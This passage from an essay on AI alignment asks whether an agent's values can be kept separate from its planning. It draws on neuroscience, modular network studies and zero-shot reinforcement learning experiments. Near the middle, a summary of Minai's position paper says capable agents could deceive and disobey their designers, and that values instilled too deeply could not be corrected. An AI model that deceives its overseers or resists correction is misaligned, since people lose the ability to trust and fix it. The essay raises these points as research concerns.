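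Learned predictors connect these circuits to the cortex. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 6. Big picture of motivation* calls them *Thought Assessors* and suggests that there are hundreds or thousands, each of which learns to predict a different innate signal. A child's first taste for cake might develop like this:

1. The child eats cake, and innate taste circuits respond to the sugar.
2. A predictor that receives input from the cortex learns which cortical activity came before the sugar signal. This includes the neurons that have come to represent cake.
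3. Later, the thought of cake activates some of the same neurons. The predictor forecasts sugar, and the innate circuits treat the plan to get cake as a good one.
4. If the cortex comes to represent cake differently, the forecast may fail, and the next piece of cake corrects it.

The fixed part of the evaluator never has to interpret the cortex's changing concepts. LeCun's critic resembles Byrnes's predictors, but LeCun's intrinsic cost takes its input from trained modules, while Byrnes's innate circuits have their own sensory inputs.

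This solution is most convincing where the body can detect what matters, as the tongue detects sugar, but no sense organ detects whether a friend is content. Byrnes thinks innate circuits also underlie kindness and guilt, but in his criticism of LeCun he says that how these circuits work is an open problem.

### How well neuroscience supports it

The best-supported claim is that some sensory information takes two routes. In fruit flies, odour signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which Byrnes assigns to the innate system. He also cites evidence that newborns attend to faces before their cortex could have learned much about what faces look like.

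Experiments with monkeys give mixed evidence on whether a preference for faces is innate. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop the usual face-selective areas of cortex, which supports Byrnes's view that the cortex learns such concepts from experience. But these monkeys also didn't look at faces more than at other things, which counts against an innate preference. In an earlier experiment by Yoichi Sugita, monkeys raised without seeing faces did prefer them when they first saw them.

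Byrnes also notes that the *telencephalon*, which largely overlaps with the learning parts of the brain, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures fit the idea that flexible behaviour requires a large learning system, but they don't show how that system communicates with the innate one. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his account a remarkable synthesis of the literature but doesn't test it, and his proposal that the brain has hundreds of separate predictors remains a hypothesis.

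A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge fits the idea of separate predictors well. Rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and they kept away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever reappeared, the rats approached it eagerly, before they had tasted the salt again. A single stored value for the lever would still have been negative. A predictor that forecasts salt would have been as accurate as before, and innate circuits could have assigned the same forecast a positive value because the body's needs had changed. But a rat that remembered what the lever signalled and judged salt by its current craving would have behaved the same way.

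## Whether evidence from brains carries over to engineered agents

If the human brain mixes valuation with thinking, a capable AI agent may have to do the same. The argument for this has three premises:

1. In brains, valuation and cognition are entangled.
2. The cause is a demand that any capable agent faces.
3. An agent built from separate modules faces the same demand, so its modules will either become entangled or perform worse than an integrated design.

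### How entangled brains are

In brains, planning and evaluation are only partly entangled. What people like influences which options come to mind, and rewards distort a rat's map of its surroundings. But EVR's intelligence scores stayed in the superior range after the injury that ruined his decision-making. Healthy people in the vending-machine experiment pressed a key less once they had eaten their fill of its food, so their wants changed without any loss of skill. That was an easy test, because both keys were in front of them and they didn't have to think of any options.

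Sometimes the standard depends on what an animal has learned. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, describes how a songbird memorises its tutor's song and compares its own singing with that memory. The same bird would have a different standard if it had a different tutor. The bird's dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its song sounds better than expected. The comparison takes place in the cortical areas that learned the tutor's song, so a bird that couldn't tell two songs apart couldn't prefer one of them.

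### Causes that machines share

An agent with unlimited computing power could work out every plan afresh. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), a blog post, describes such an agent as fully factored, meaning that engineers could easily swap its world model, planner or reward function. But planning afresh at every step takes so much computation that engineers instead train policies and critics to store the results, and these policies and critics are tied to one reward function. The post treats full separation as one end of a trade-off between flexibility and computation, with people and deep learning systems somewhere in the middle. How steep this trade-off becomes for more capable agents is an open question.

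An agent also has to decide which plans to consider, and the simulation by Morris and colleagues suggests that it does better when past value guides which ones it proposes. This counts against a value-neutral planner. Designers could still change the planner and evaluator independently, because a planner can take its current goal as an input, as ValuePlanner's generator does.

Brains and many AI agents both learn from reward. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) treats both as systems with value functions, decision rules and learning rules. Any part of such a system that learned from past rewards is likely to still reflect them after the rewards change. But engineers can choose which parts of an agent learn from reward, and the basic training of JEPA world models uses no reward.

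### Causes peculiar to brains

Brains evolved by small changes, and each generation had to survive with the design it inherited. This could have left valuation mixed with other functions even if the mixing has no benefit. Evolutionary history can't be the only cause, because artificial networks without one show the same mixing. MuZero's world model was most accurate for plans MuZero already favoured, and silencing the neurons that forecast a language model's success removed much of the model's mathematical ability.

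Animals also have to keep their bodies in balance. Mineault and colleagues note that water stops being rewarding once a person is no longer thirsty, and that rewards change over a lifetime. These changes make human values hard to describe, but they don't make them inseparable from abilities. An engineer could give the table-clearing robot 10 points for reaching its charger with the battery at 10%, and none for reaching it at 95%. The reward would depend on the robot's body but would still be a separate rule that the engineer could replace.

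Connections between neurons take up space and energy, which pushes brains towards separation. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) discusses evidence that networks can form modules when connections carry a penalty. Standard artificial networks have no penalty for distance, so they may be more entangled than brains. Mineault and colleagues cite work suggesting that artificial networks represent information in a denser, more tangled way. Estimates of a machine's entanglement based on the brain's could therefore be too low.

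### Whether separate modules stay separate

Structurally separate modules can still end up doing the same job. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks from two modules and showed each module one handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if they differed. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

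The researchers measured structural separation by

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of possible connections between the modules that actually exist. $Q$ is 0 when every neuron connects to every other, and approaches 0.5 as the modules lose contact. In an earlier version of the study, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used modules of 100 neurons. Networks with a $Q$ of 0.35, which is high, showed little or no specialisation. On two of three measures, specialisation began to rise only when $p$ fell below 0.01, which means fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction.

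In the 2025 study, modules specialised more when they had few neurons or few connections between them, and when the two digits varied independently. They specialised less when both modules saw both digits, much as a planner and an evaluator may see the same scene. Shortages of different resources can therefore have opposite effects, since too little time to plan leads an agent to store old evaluations in its planner, while too few neurons or connections lead its modules to specialise.

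These results support the premise that modules become entangled if engineers train them together and connect them widely. Accuracy rose with the number of connections, which fits the claim that separation reduces performance, although extra connections also give a network more weights to train. But the networks were tiny and did no planning. Engineers can also build the parts separately, and a reward function written as a few lines of fixed code can't change as the planner learns.

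### What researchers who draw on neuroscience conclude

In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues suggest copying selected features of the brain, such as robust perception and cooperation, rather than the whole brain, because people are biased and wage war. They also consider working out the brain's reward function for use in AI. Both this idea and Byrnes's plan to edit innate drives and install them in machines assume that researchers can separate a person's rewards from the rest of the brain.

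One method would start from dopamine signals. If they carry the temporal-difference error $\delta$, rearranging its formula gives the reward:

$$r = \delta - \gamma V(s') + V(s)$$

For the robot whose glass wobbled, this gives −2.7 − 6 + 7.7 = −1, the penalty for one trip. To do this calculation for a brain, researchers would also have to know both value estimates, and dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal. Mineault and colleagues call the overall project promising but list serious obstacles. Different objectives can fit the same brain data about equally well, and there is little data on how people come to value things such as money or art.

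Later work also proposes borrowing from brains. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests training large AI models on signals from brain regions involved in valuation, such as the ventral striatum, to supplement preference ratings. Many of these signals are value estimates, so they might not reveal the standards used to make those estimates. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) recommends adding actions, compositional structure and episodic memory, which are features of cognition more than of values. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggests social instincts and domestication as inspiration for alignment. Domestication changed animals' bodies and brains along with their temperament, so it isn't a clear case of temperament changing on its own.

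Minai's *Bounded Alignment* (2025) comes closest to making the full argument from brains. He argues that people should expect generally intelligent agents to be no better aligned than well-behaved humans and trained animals. He thinks the best achievable result is *bounded alignment*, where almost everyone affected by an agent finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time.

Minai argues that a useful agent, such as a robot waiter, would have to set its own subgoals, cope with surprises and keep learning, because nobody can list every situation in advance. He argues that these abilities would also let it deceive and disobey, so designers have to trade safety against usefulness. He adds that an agent's values depend on its perception, drives, world model and possible actions, so alignment has to be implicit in all of them. He would therefore teach an agent values in stages alongside abilities,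 as children learn them, until it finds violating those values intolerable.

Being able to do harm doesn't make an agent inclined to do it, however. Minai's paper is a position paper with no experiments, so the limit it proposes on reliability rests largely on analogy. He expects more trouble from AI agents because they could differ from animals, for example by copying their own minds, but these differences also weaken the inference from animals to machines. His remedy could also make mistakes permanent, because if engineers instilled the wrong values too deeply to erase, nobody could correct them. Minai does, however, also want agents that tolerate correction.

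### Advantages that engineers have

Some conventional software already separates goals from search without making the search less effective. A route planner stores the travel time and toll for each road and searches for the route with the lowest total cost. Suppose a motorway takes 50 minutes with an £8 toll, and a back road takes 70 minutes and is free. For a driver who values an hour at £30, the motorway costs £33 and the back road £35. For a driver who values an hour at £12, the motorway costs £18 and the back road £14. The same search correctly picks the motorway for the first driver and the back road for the second.

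This works because the map contains all the information the objective depends on and the search is guaranteed to find the best route. If a driver wanted quiet roads, somebody would first have to add noise levels to the map. Entanglement can also return when speed matters. On large maps, some planners calculate shortcuts in advance for one measure, such as travel time, and have to recalculate them if the measure changes. In 2011 Daniel Delling and colleagues at Microsoft separated the preparation that depends only on the road layout from the part that depends on the measure. Their planner could then switch to a new measure for a whole continent in a few seconds, which removed most of the entanglement that limited computation had caused.

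Being able to replace an agent's objective is of little use if nobody can write the new one, and most goals are harder to write down than a driver's. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that realistic decisions depend on a vast number of interacting variables, whose effects nobody can assess separately.

Chess engines also have replaceable parts. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a leading engine, made it stronger by adding a neural network as an evaluator while keeping its search. This changed how the engine estimates its chances, but its goal was still to win. If the goal were to get checkmated, the rules and the general search method would still work, but the engine would need a new evaluator and new shortcuts for deciding which moves to skip.

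Engineers also have tools that evolution and neuroscientists lack. Mineault and colleagues point out that AI researchers can read every weight, transfer activity from one run to another, and delete or swap layers. Engineers can also make a thousand copies of an agent, change only the evaluator in half of them, and run them all in the same situations. They can freeze a part so that later training doesn't change it, at least until the agent has to learn something new. A workshop report also called *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) warns that continual learning poses new problems for certification.

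Structural separation can make an agent easier to inspect even when changing one part alone doesn't fix its behavior. If the table-clearing robot stays noisy after its evaluator changes, engineers can use a log of plans and scores to see whether the planner never proposed a quiet plan or the evaluator gave one a low score. These faults need different repairs. But engineers can't tell from the log why the planner left out a quiet plan.

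### Swapping evaluators on a fixed planner

Researchers could test the argument directly. They would train a planner and world model with evaluator A, freeze both, connect evaluator B, and measure the results by B's standard. The loss of skill would be

$$L = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{swap}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_B - S_{\text{random}}}$$

where $S_{\text{swap}}$ is the score after the swap, $S_B$ is the score of a similar agent trained for B from the start, and $S_{\text{random}}$ is the score of an agent that acts at random. With scores of 6, 8 and 3, the loss is 40%. B should be an exact rule, because errors in a trained evaluator would also lower the score.

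A small loss wouldn't refute the argument by itself, because separate modules might avoid entanglement but perform worse. Researchers would have to compare the agent before the swap with an integrated agent that had the same data and computing power. To find the cause of a loss, they could supply good plans from outside. If that removed the loss, the planner had failed to propose such plans. If the loss remained, they could replace the learned world model with an accurate simulator.

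Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) ran a test close to this one in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* They trained agents without rewards on recorded movements in simulated environments, then gave them reward functions for 13 tasks. The agents had to act without further training or planning.

The most successful method extends the successor representation to many policies. It learns a list of numbers $B(s)$ for each state, and a list $F(s,a,z)$ that summarises where action $a$ leads when the agent is pursuing a goal with code $z$. A new reward function gets its code from an average over the training data, and the agent picks the action with the highest score:

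$$z = \mathbb{E}[\,r(s)\,B(s)\,] \qquad\qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{T} z$$

Suppose half of the robot's training data shows the sink, with $B = (1, 0)$, and half shows the balcony, with $B = (0, 1)$. If the sink is worth 10 points and the balcony 50, the code is (5, 25). Walking to the kitchen, with $F = (1.8, 0)$, scores 9, and walking to the balcony, with $F = (0, 1.6)$, scores 40, so the robot goes to the balcony. It ignored the balcony when it had only an ordinary successor representation.

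With good training data, this method reached 85% of the performance of agents trained separately for each task on the same data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the figure at about 80%. Both figures fit a mild version of the claim that flexible agents perform worse. The method also guarantees the best behaviour only for a limited family of rewards. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that a code of finite length can't distinguish every reward function. If the robot's code didn't distinguish loud landings from quiet ones, it would clear the table in the same way whether or not its owner penalised noise. *TD-JEPA* (2025) has since extended such tests to 13 domains with four to eight tasks each, including object manipulation.

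Touati and colleagues prepared their agents for many goals from the start, so their result doesn't show how much skill an agent trained for one goal would lose when given a new one. Engineers could try to reduce that loss by training the world model without rewards, giving the planner the new goal as an input and allowing more time for search. If the loss stayed large anyway, that would support the argument from brains. If it shrank and the agent still did its original task about as well as an integrated one, the entanglement would be mostly a result of how the agent was trained.
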